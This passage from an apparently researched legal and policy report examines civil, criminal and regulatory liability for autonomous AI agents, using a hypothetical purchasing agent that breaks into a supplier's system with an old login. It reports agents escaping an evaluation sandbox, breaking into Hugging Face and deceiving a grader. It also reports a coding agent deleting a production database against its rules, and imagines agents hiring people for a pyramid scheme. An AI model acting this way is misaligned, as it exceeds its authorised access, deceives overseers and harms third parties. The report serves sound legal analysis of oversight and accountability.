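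Members of Congress have proposed several ways to change the law:

- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, which Stanciuc also describes, would hold developers liable for not reasonably restricting what their models can hack. This is still a test of fault.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue.
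- The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

The last of these fits a self-set goal most closely, because the fact that nobody intended the action would be a reason for liability instead of an excuse. It would also suit the supplier, a third party, as long as the clause covered financial loss and the developer could not escape liability by proving it had been careful. The wholesaler's own liability would presumably still depend on ordinary law.

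The SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who announced an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026: *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the Act among the strongest federal proposals so far and notes that it would not override stronger state laws. Congress has passed none of these bills.

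### Borrowing from self-driving cars

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper from the European think tank Interface, instead proposes dividing liability according to how independently the agent works, an idea it takes from British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, criminal responsibility for how the car drives itself passes from the person in the driver's seat to the company behind the technology. Under an earlier act, from 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

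Interface proposes five levels for AI agents, based on how broad the agent's tasks are, who controls when and how it acts, and which tools it can access. At the lowest two, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user remains mostly liable. At the third and fourth, liability begins to shift towards the developer and the companies that integrate the agent into other systems. At the fifth, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and the developer bears most of the liability. The purchasing agent would be near the top level, so the developer would replace the wholesaler as the main defendant.

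It makes sense for liability to follow control, but it is harder to tell who controls an agent than who controls a car. A passenger in a self-driving car cannot affect the steering. The wholesaler could not control the agent in July either, but it had chosen the agent's instructions and logins. A car also has a self-driving mode that the authorities have approved, so a court can ask whether it was on when the car crashed. An agent may place orders by itself but ask permission to pay for them, so it operates at two levels of autonomy at once.

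The levels could also encourage users to supervise the agent less, since that could shift liability to the developer. Developers could shift it back by adding requests for approval that users soon learn to click through. Courts could limit both tactics by asking what control each party could realistically have used, but that would bring back much of the argument about reasonable care that fixed levels are meant to avoid.

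The insurance scheme might be the more useful part to copy, because victims would receive money before anyone had worked out why the agent acted as it did. But Parliament would have to extend the scheme to help the supplier, because the 2018 act covers death, injury and damage to property, and the supplier has lost only money.

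## Can anyone be guilty of a crime that only the agent planned?

The supplier can report the break-in to the police even if nobody has to compensate it for its $80,000. Using an old login to look through another company's files is usually a crime, and a human buyer who did it could go to prison. In the purchasing case, prosecutors would need a person or a company to charge, because nobody can prosecute software.

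Most serious crimes require a guilty act and a guilty mind in the same defendant at the same time. A traveller who takes a stranger's identical suitcase by mistake performs the act of theft without the intention to steal. An agent's self-set goal can separate act from intention in a new way. The agent carries out the break-in and, so far as there is a plan, the agent made it, but criminal courts do not recognise software as having a mind, and the wholesaler's managers never thought of breaking in. Some scholars would let courts ascribe intent to an agent, which is easier to accept when the consequence is financial than when it is imprisonment.

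### What counts as illegal access

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). To convict someone of the offence closest to the July break-in, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant:

1. accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond the access they were authorised to have;
2. did so intentionally; and
3. obtained information from a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet.

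The maximum sentence for a first offence is normally one year in prison, but it rises to five if the defendant acted for commercial advantage, which is the obvious reason to want a rival's prices. The Act also gives the supplier another possible civil claim if it lost at least $5,000 within a year. The supplier would still have to prove intent, and the losses that count are mainly the costs of investigating the intrusion and repairing the damage.

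An old login may still give authorisation. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that under *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, people exceed their authorised access if they enter off-limits parts of a computer, but not if they look at permitted information for an improper purpose. So if the supplier had never cancelled the wholesaler's account, and every account holder could see the prices, there may have been no illegal access. More likely, the supplier kept other customers' prices in files that the wholesaler had no right to open.

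A written warning from the supplier would remove most of the doubt. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company kept accessing Facebook's systems after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this access was unauthorised even though Facebook's users had willingly given the company their logins.

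Intent is harder to prove. The classic case about a program that did more than its author wanted is *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program in 1988 that spread much faster than he expected and crashed computers across the United States. He argued that he had not meant to do any damage. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use, and the statute then required no further intent. The wholesaler's managers had no such intent, since they deployed their program to buy stock.

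Congress has since changed the law so that causing damage recklessly can be an offence, but only if the defendant accessed the computer intentionally. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 likewise requires that the defendant intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. In both countries, being careless about which systems an agent might enter is not enough to convict someone of these offences.

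### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Before a court considers intent, it has to decide who accessed the computer. American judges faced this question about an AI agent in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, which has an optional assistant that can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, tried to block it, and in November 2025 sued under the CFAA and a similar California statute.

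On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to keep the assistant out while the case continued. She found that Amazon had not authorised the access, whatever permission the user had given, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). A week later, the Ninth Circuit suspended the order until it could decide Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

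On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the judges understood the technology. The browser on the user's computer requests pages from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the assistant to carry out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the judges concluded that Perplexity had not accessed them. They concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help, and that the assistant itself had not, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

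Amazon petitioned the full court on 18 August to rehear the appeal, Yona reports for FindLaw. A software industry association supported the petition, arguing that the decision left "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). That ruling sent the case back to the district court, where Amazon can still pursue its claims.

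The ruling makes the user the obvious suspect when an agent breaks into a system, but it does not establish that the user is guilty. Comet's users had told the assistant to shop on Amazon, so there was little doubt that they meant to go there. Perplexity argued that any intent was the users' because the assistant acted at their direction. That argument doesn't work for the purchasing agent, because nobody had directed it to enter the supplier's system.

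The judges also relied on a finding that the assistant could not operate entirely on its own (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Ropes & Gray expects that the analysis may change for agents that act with less direction or that contact other companies' servers directly. If the purchasing agent ran on the developer's servers, a court might decide that the developer had accessed the supplier's system, but the developer did not intend the break-in either.

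The judges chose the narrower reading of the CFAA partly because of the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." In a comment on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against the users instead. Perhaps it could, but judges who worry about criminalising people for shopping with an agent seem unlikely to interpret "intentionally" to cover unauthorised access that the user knew nothing about.

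### Intending the break-in, or avoiding the truth

To prove direct intent, a prosecutor would have to show that somebody at the wholesaler meant the agent to enter the supplier's system and knew it had no permission. Records of earlier sessions might provide the evidence. Suppose the agent reported in June that it had used an old login at another supplier and found useful prices, and a manager replied, "Good work, keep going." The manager had then adopted the agent's idea, and a jury could find that the manager intended the July break-in as well.

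The case is weaker if the manager read the June report and did nothing, because knowing that an agent might do something again is different from wanting it to. A prosecutor would look for other evidence that the manager welcomed the break-ins, such as an e-mail in which the manager used the prices in a negotiation.

Defendants are wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law. A manager who receives a warning about old logins and then switches off the agent's reports may meet the test. A manager who never opens the notes from 500 sessions probably doesn't, because that is ordinary neglect. Without an earlier warning, it would be hard to show that the manager suspected anything.

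Wilful blindness also has limited use under the CFAA because it can substitute only for knowledge. It could help prove that the manager knew the login was off limits, but the prosecutor would still have to show that the manager intended the agent to use it.

### Leaving the agent running

Recklessness means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so warnings from earlier sessions are especially useful evidence of it. A manager who gave the agent logins in May, when it had no history of misusing them, was careless at most. If the manager then learned in June that the agent had twice tried old logins, leaving it running with the same access could well be reckless.

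When an agent pursues a standing goal, the guilty act may seem to come before anyone knew of the risk. The wholesaler deployed the agent in January, and a manager who learned of the risk in June could argue that everything they actually did was innocent at the time. English judges dealt with a similar argument in *R v Miller* (1983). James Miller fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and went to sleep in another room without doing anything about it. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because, although he had started the fire by accident, he was responsible for dealing with it once he knew. A court could reason the same way about someone who discovers that their agent is breaking into systems and lets it continue.

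However, Miller was guilty because the offence covered recklessness. The American and British offences of unauthorised access require intent, so a prosecutor who can prove only recklessness may have no suitable crime to charge.

Endangerment offences can fill this gap when an agent puts people in physical danger. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have used as a template, recklessly putting another person in danger of death or serious injury is a crime. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anybody was hurt, or why the agent acted as it did. Someone might be guilty if they know that a home agent has switched off the heating during a frost and still leave that agent in charge of an elderly relative's boiler. The offence would not apply to the purchasing agent's break-in, which put nobody in physical danger.

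### When the agent hires people

A person can also commit a crime through an innocent agent, the legal term for someone who does not know what they are doing. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She did not know it was poisoned, and she ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of the child's murder. American federal law similarly punishes anyone who wilfully causes another person to commit a criminal act.

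The rule makes a planner responsible for someone else's act, and Saunders was trying to kill somebody. Nobody at the wholesaler planned anything, so a prosecutor could not apply the rule by comparing the purchasing agent to Saunders's wife. A warning from an earlier session would help the prosecutor only if it showed that a manager knew what the agent would do and used the agent for that purpose.

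Krook is more concerned with the reverse, where the AI makes the plan and people carry out parts of it. An agent with a payment card can hire people, whom Krook calls taskers, through sites such as Fiverr or through RentAHuman, which exists for this purpose. In Krook's main example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires taskers to register a company, arrange its finances and organise meetings. Within weeks the scheme is operating, and the user, who never intended a crime, is horrified.

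The taskers are guilty only if they knew the essential facts that made the scheme criminal, although a tasker who suspected a crime and deliberately asked no questions might count as knowing. If they knew nothing, they are innocent agents of a planner that nobody can prosecute. Likewise, if the purchasing agent had paid a freelancer to phone the supplier's help desk and ask it to reactivate the old login, a freelancer who believed the request was genuine would probably be innocent. Krook also points out that when the user is anonymous, the tasker may be the only person the police can identify, so the police have a reason to look for ways to hold the tasker responsible.

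Krook considers whether the user, agent, developer and tasker would be liable in five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. Liability is clear in only one, where a user deliberately employs an agent to commit a crime. In ten, it depends on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and in nine the party is not liable. The count of nine exaggerates the problem, because five of them are the agent itself, which cannot be liable in any scenario. There is also little gap in the law if the agent goes unpunished but the user who planned the crime goes to prison. The pyramid scheme with unwitting taskers is a better argument for reform than the count.

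In one respect, English law leaves a wider gap in liability than Krook suggests. If a user asks for one crime and the agent commits a more serious one of the same kind, Krook would hold the user responsible if they foresaw it, based on a 1985 case about human accomplices. But the UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), so foresight is now only evidence that an accomplice intended the crime.

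### Charging the company

In the United States, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it in the course of their work and at least partly to benefit the company. The prosecutor must still find an employee who committed the crime, and an AI agent is not an employee. Adding together what several employees knew might show that the company had been warned, but courts have been reluctant to use this combined knowledge to prove a guilty mind. According to Krook, English law has traditionally looked to the few directors and senior managers who represent the company's "controlling mind and will".

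The UK also has offences of failing to prevent bribery and fraud. Companies can be guilty of these without knowing about the crime, unless they had proper procedures to prevent it. But somebody working for the company must have committed the bribery or fraud, so these offences don't cover a crime that only software planned.

Krook prefers an Australian idea called systems intentionality, which judges discussed in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). It allows a court to infer a company's state of mind from its policies and practices. Suppose the wholesaler gave its agent every login it had, never removed any, and changed nothing after three warnings. A court could conclude that the wholesaler had accepted the risk of break-ins, even if no single manager had. The warnings would be important evidence that the company knew of the danger when it kept the same practices. However, *Productivity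 Partners* was a consumer protection case, and Krook accepts that using the idea against AI companies would require changes to criminal law.

### What Executive Order 14409 tells prosecutors

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Most of the order concerns the government's own cyber defences and its cooperation with AI developers, but section 4 instructs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). This includes anyone who employs AI agents to unlawfully access data that is "subsequently used for a criminal or unlawful purpose".

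Read loosely, those words could describe the wholesaler, because it employed an agent that obtained data unlawfully, and somebody might later have misused the prices. But Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* explains that the order creates no new crimes, and a president cannot remove a requirement that Congress put in a statute. All three laws require intent or knowledge, so the order does not apply to a user who wanted no crime. Baker McKenzie describes the order's targets as "bad actors". The order may still lead to more investigations of break-ins by agents, and an investigation could uncover a message like the manager's "keep going".

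### New offences and bad luck

Krook argues that leaving such crimes unpunished is unjust to the victims and removes any deterrent. One proposal is to make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. This would at least require a guilty mind, but Krook concedes that it might catch researchers who test those safeguards. It also would not apply to the wholesaler, which bypassed nothing. Krook also proposes strict criminal liability, which would make users and taskers liable for commonly known risks, and developers liable for dangers to society as a whole, much as the law treats chemical leaks.

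The main objection to strict liability is that it can punish people for bad luck. Suppose 1,000 wholesalers use the same agent with the same sensible precautions, and one wholesaler's agent breaks into a supplier's system. That wholesaler would be guilty of a crime although it had behaved exactly like the other 999. Insurance can cover damages but not a prison sentence. The threat of prison would also do little to improve precautions that are already sensible, though it might persuade some businesses not to use agents at all.

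Criminal law allows luck to affect punishment. A dangerous driver who kills someone faces a longer sentence than one who gets home safely, but both have done something wrong. Strict liability would let luck decide whether a blameless person is guilty. Many pollution and food safety offences impose strict liability, but they mostly lead to fines for companies, and some have a defence for defendants who took reasonable care. Krook would require the risk to be common knowledge, which brings the proposal closer to negligence.

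A narrower offence would largely avoid the problem. Legislators could make it a crime to keep running an agent after learning that it has tried to break into a system, without taking reasonable steps to stop it. Unlike strict liability, this would punish owners for a choice they made, whether or not anybody suffered a loss. The offence would also have to cover wilful blindness, or owners would have a reason to switch off their agents' reports. Legislators would have to decide what counts as a warning too, since software that looks for suspicious behaviour produces many false alarms.

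### The July login

On the original facts, nobody in the purchasing case seems to be guilty of unauthorised access. The wholesaler's managers did not know what the agent was planning, and the developer meant to sell a purchasing agent. The result could change if a manager had learned something in June:

| What happened in June | Is the manager guilty under the CFAA? |
|---|---|
| The manager noticed nothing unusual | No, because the manager did not intend the access |
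| The manager learned that the agent had tried an old login, and did nothing | Probably not, because this is recklessness |
| The manager learned this and switched off the agent's reports | Possibly, but wilful blindness may not prove intent |
| The manager learned this and told the agent to keep going | Probably, if the supplier's files were off-limits |

In the last case, the wholesaler could be guilty too, because the manager was acting for the company. In the second case, the supplier would have strong evidence for a negligence claim, and the manager might be guilty under the narrower offence if legislators created it.

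The managers could also commit a crime after the break-in. If they found out in August how the agent had obtained the rival's prices and used the prices anyway, they might be guilty of a trade secrets offence that covers people who knowingly receive stolen secrets. If they also left the agent running with the same logins and it broke into another system, they could no longer claim they had no warning.

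## What must companies do before such an agent causes harm?

A prosecutor in the purchasing case must prove that someone intended the agent to enter the supplier's system. A regulator can avoid this problem by requiring precautions and penalising companies that skip them, whatever the agent later does. But most regulatory schemes either check products before release or investigate accidents after they happen, and the purchasing agent became dangerous after its release and before any accident.

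### Does the AI Act apply to agents?

The EU's AI Act covers machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", a system counts whether or not it changes after release, so an agent that rewrites its notes or adopts its own goals is still covered. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions cover them, but it calls the Commission's thinking about agents "only preliminary".

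The Act bans a few practices, including harmful manipulation, but most of its detailed duties apply only to high-risk systems. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the main high-risk areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk. Buying stock for a wholesaler is in none of these groups, so most of the Act would not apply to the purchasing agent.

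The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the areas on Arthur Cox's list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company that deploys a recruitment agent therefore has about a year before the duties apply. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines in May on which systems are high-risk. The guidelines are not strictly binding, but regulators are likely to follow them.

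A transparency duty already applies to ordinary agents. Since August 2026, providers (the Act's term for developers) must design interactive AI so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the notice must appear at the start of the first interaction, and that an agent talking only to another machine need not give one. A salesperson would therefore learn from the first e-mail that the wholesaler's buyer was an AI, but the rule would not require another notice if the buyer's aims later changed.

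### What is a general agent for?

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This purpose is easy to state for software that marks exams, but the provider of a general agent might write "an assistant for office work", which would cover almost any aim the agent could adopt.

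Under this definition, an agent cannot change its own intended purpose. The purchasing agent still counted as a purchasing agent while it broke into the supplier's system, because that was the purpose stated in its documentation. Defining purpose by what an agent pursues would match its behaviour more closely, but the provider would then have to classify the product by aims that did not yet exist.

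The Act partly makes up for this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which it defines to include uses that result from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. An agent that joins a plan proposed by another agent fits this definition fairly well. The definition less clearly covers an agent that comes up with a harmful plan on its own, although the provider must also consider other risks that come to light after release.

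The problem becomes practical when an agent moves into a high-risk area. Suppose the wholesaler's agent, still trying to keep costs down, starts ranking warehouse staff by speed and recommending who should lose shifts. Evaluating workers is a high-risk use. Under article 25, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
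- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

If a manager asked for the rankings, the wholesaler changed the purpose and would need the risk management, technical documentation and formal assessment that the Act requires of a provider. If the agent began ranking people unprompted and nobody noticed, on a literal reading nobody changed the purpose. A regulator could reasonably say that the wholesaler changed it once a manager started using the rankings, but that would not cover the weeks before anyone looked at them.

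The original provider normally has to help a deployer that takes over its duties, unless the provider clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. Developers of general agents therefore have good reason to write "not for employment decisions" in their terms, whether or not they design the agent to avoid such decisions.

The Commission may clear up some of this. It plans guidance on responsibilities along the supply chain, substantial modification and monitoring after sale, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

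### Five hundred small changes

A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system modified in this way needs a new assessment. The product liability directive uses a similar idea to decide when a changed product counts as a new one.

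For systems that keep learning, the AI Act makes an exception for changes the provider planned and documented at the start. If a provider wrote that its agent would save notes and adapt to each customer's preferences, much of what builds up in the agent's memory would look like a planned change. The exception presumably wouldn't cover an agent that learned to use other companies' logins.

The Act also does not explain how to treat many small changes that add up to a large one. The purchasing agent may have changed very little from one session to the next, yet become quite different by July. A regulator who compared each version only with the one before would never find a substantial modification. Comparing the July agent with the documentation the provider prepared for its release would make more sense.

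Two other duties suit gradual change better. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime. If a system keeps learning, they must also design it to reduce feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later work. An agent that reads its own mistaken notes creates such a loop, although a provider might dispute that saving notes is "learning" when the underlying model stays the same.

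### Oversight and logs

The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to do so effectively, which includes understanding its limits, avoiding trusting it too much, overriding its decisions and stopping it. The deployer has to assign competent people to this job, monitor the system, and suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk. Oversight works best when the system makes a decision that a supervisor can recognise and override. A supervisor could refuse a two-year contract, but might see no reason to object to a note that the wholesaler prefers long contracts.

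High-risk systems must also record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and both provider and deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under that minimum, the companies in the purchasing case could lawfully delete logs of the January sessions during July, the month of the break-in, and lose the record of how the agent first interpreted its instructions. The Act also doesn't expressly require anyone to keep old versions of an agent's memory, so a log might show that the agent updated a file on 12 April without showing what the file contained before.

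These duties would not bind the wholesaler, because its agent is not high-risk. The company behind the language model might have separate duties if the model poses "systemic risk" under the Act. The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards that classification, and that the provider of such a model must manage risks from autonomous behaviour. This work could reveal a general tendency to misuse logins, but not what one copy had learned from six months at a particular wholesaler.

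### Why nobody had to report the Hugging Face break-in

American legislators have concentrated on the largest developers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They do not have to tell the public.

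According to KQED, OpenAI did not have to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, because a reportable incident must kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Under the statute, harm is catastrophic only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

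The words "single incident" could exclude agents that do modest harm in many places. If agents at 13,000 wholesalers each cost a supplier $80,000, the total would be $1.04 billion, but the developer could still argue that these were 13,000 separate incidents, each too small to require a report.

The exclusion for evaluations may be narrower than KQED suggests. It applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI designed its exercises to test hacking, but many of the agents tried to deceive a grader they believed OpenAI was using. California could argue that the exclusion did not apply, but it would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

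Normally every three months, SB 53 also requires large developers to send the same office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This makes them reassess agents they are already running, but only their own agents and only for catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 came closer than the final Act to covering goals an agent sets for itself. It counted a model's autonomous behaviour "other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if that behaviour showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments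 brought the Act closer to California's law. The earlier wording might have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody requested it, but the state would have had to link the break-in to a risk of much greater harm.

Neither statute would place any duty on the wholesaler. Both deal with what a large developer plans before release and reports after a disaster, and a supplier's $80,000 loss is far too small to qualify as a disaster.

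### What American agencies expect of deployers

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) published advice for deployers, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, with the National Security Agency and its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to Reed Smith, the guidance focuses on systems of several agents, each with its own model, tools, permissions and memory.

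Guidance described by Baker McKenzie warns that it can be difficult to trace who is responsible for an agent's decisions. It recommends human oversight, logging, monitoring, clear accountability and least-privilege access, which gives an agent only the access its task requires. If an agent buys from one supplier on Monday and another on Tuesday, it needs different logins each day, so least privilege works properly only if someone also removes access the agent no longer needs. Baker McKenzie itself advises companies to review agents periodically as their abilities and uses change. All of this is guidance, and a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

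The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act against companies of any size. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson promised in a speech on 25 September to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that people don't normally wonder how to deal with a tool that has simply followed an instruction. He also said that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

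The last claim doesn't fit the evidence from July. METR's records show agents that understood their instructions and departed from them. Brinsa describes another case that doesn't fit, from April 2026. A coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, ran into a login problem, found an access token for the company's cloud service in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the live database and the backups in about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, which it broke, but the token allowed the deletion and the cloud provider didn't ask for confirmation.

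Ferguson's practical conclusion still holds in these examples because people chose what the agent could access, whether or not it obeyed. Brinsa draws the same lesson from PocketOS, where the agent's access mattered more than the written rules.

Ferguson has, however, argued for limits on developers' liability. In a 2024 dissent he opposed a case against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake consumer reviews, because he thought a provider should be liable only if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product unlawfully. On the same day he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. On this view, a developer that saw its purchasing agent misuse logins in testing and still advertised it as safe would be more likely to be held liable than one that had only built a capable agent. But these are one official's views, and Brinsa points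 out that no rule, statute or court decision yet supports the September speech.

### Putting a name to each agent

Singapore's government agency for digital development, IMDA, has issued more detailed advice for companies that run agents over long periods in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

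IMDA advises deployers to give every agent a unique identity and tie it to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A central system should issue the identities, track each agent's permissions and remove unneeded identities. The wholesaler's records would then name its purchasing department, and perhaps the manager who approved the logins in May. Allowing an agent to be tied to a supervising agent is a weakness, since the agents on the Hugging Face message board also took assignments from one another, and any chain of supervising agents needs to end with a person or a department.

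Under the framework, permissions should also normally last for a set period or a single session, and the agent should not be able to pass them on. In one of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a data company in Hong Kong, gives its payroll agent a new authorisation each month, with a cap on the total payment. In another, Tencent's coding agent needs new permission to edit files in every session, but once a user approves a command for a project, that approval is permanent. Permanent approvals mean fewer interruptions for users, but they can stay in force after they are no longer needed.

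On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued the country's main policy on agents, whose title Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates as "Implementation Opinions". They call for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for users, those that need the user's authorisation and those an agent may make alone. Users must keep the right to know what an agent decides and the final say over it. The three bodies also propose exploring registration platforms with information on each agent's identity, developer and certifications. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to determine permitted uses and apply measures such as filing, testing and recalls, while oversight of office agents would rely mostly on self-assessment and industry rules.

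A right to the final decision does little to help a user who doesn't know that a decision is pending. The wholesaler had the final say in July in that it could have stopped the agent at any time. The Opinions also let platforms and service providers define each side's responsibilities in their terms and user agreements, so a provider could use those documents to name the user as the responsible person.

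In September, China's highest court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, covering fault, platforms' liability and the burden of proof (MLex, *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open*, 2026). *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that claimants must show that the provider of a software-based system was at fault, but that, according to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. A Chinese court might therefore scrutinize the developer of the purchasing agent more closely than IMDA would, since IMDA starts with the deployer.

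Other Chinese measures add little for this kind of agent. In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent launched a voluntary convention covering trust systems and internal oversight (ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026)). Binding rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July, but they exclude workplace assistants. The rules led two popular apps, Doubao and Qwen, to switch off custom agents, and China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that users also lost access to their stored conversations. Shutting an agent down can destroy the records needed to explain what it did.

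### Which duties would have caught the purchasing agent?

The duties differ in whether they deal with change over time or with a single moment:

| Duty | Main source | Effect in the purchasing case |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions that expire | Singapore | The agent loses the old login before July |
| Review after a change | Singapore; the AI Act for high-risk systems | Somebody examines the new access in May |
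| Regular audit or monitoring | Singapore, CISA; the AI Act for high-risk systems | Somebody may notice the unused login or a drift in the notes |
| Register of agents | Singapore within each company; China is exploring a wider one | Shows who is responsible, but not what the agent is trying to do |
| Approval of a risky action | Singapore; China in general terms | Stops the contract, and the break-in if software recognises the danger |
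| Notice that a buyer is an AI | AI Act | One message at first contact |
| Incident report | SB 53, RAISE Act | None, because the loss is too small |

Expiry is probably the most useful of these, because it works even if nobody understands the agent's goals. If each stored login lapsed after 30 days unless a person renewed it, the access granted in May would have lapsed by the end of June. But people may renew everything. An agent with 40 logins would generate about 480 requests a year, and a busy manager might approve them in batches. IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change a request and how quickly they respond, since very few refusals and very fast answers are signs that nobody is really checking.

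Reviews triggered by a change work well when people make the change. The grant of access in May would have triggered one under IMDA's framework, which lists modified tools and updated models among the possible triggers. The framework also lists anomalous behaviour, but the wholesaler would have had to notice the agent's new interest in a rival's prices before it could review it. Companies therefore also need reviews on fixed dates. Dayos, another company in IMDA's case studies, lets an agent handle 60% of its internal IT requests without an engineer and has a reviewer audit a sample every two weeks.

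These schemes are weakest on records of an agent's memory. IMDA wants companies to log an agent's actions and decisions, giving priority to high-risk activities, and to prevent anyone from deleting records of failures. In April, a note about the wholesaler's preference for long contracts would not have looked risky or like a failure. A better rule would require deployers to save a dated copy of an agent's memory at regular intervals and keep the copies while the standing goal remains in force and for some time afterwards. The files are mostly text, so storage would cost little, but copies containing personal information would raise privacy problems.

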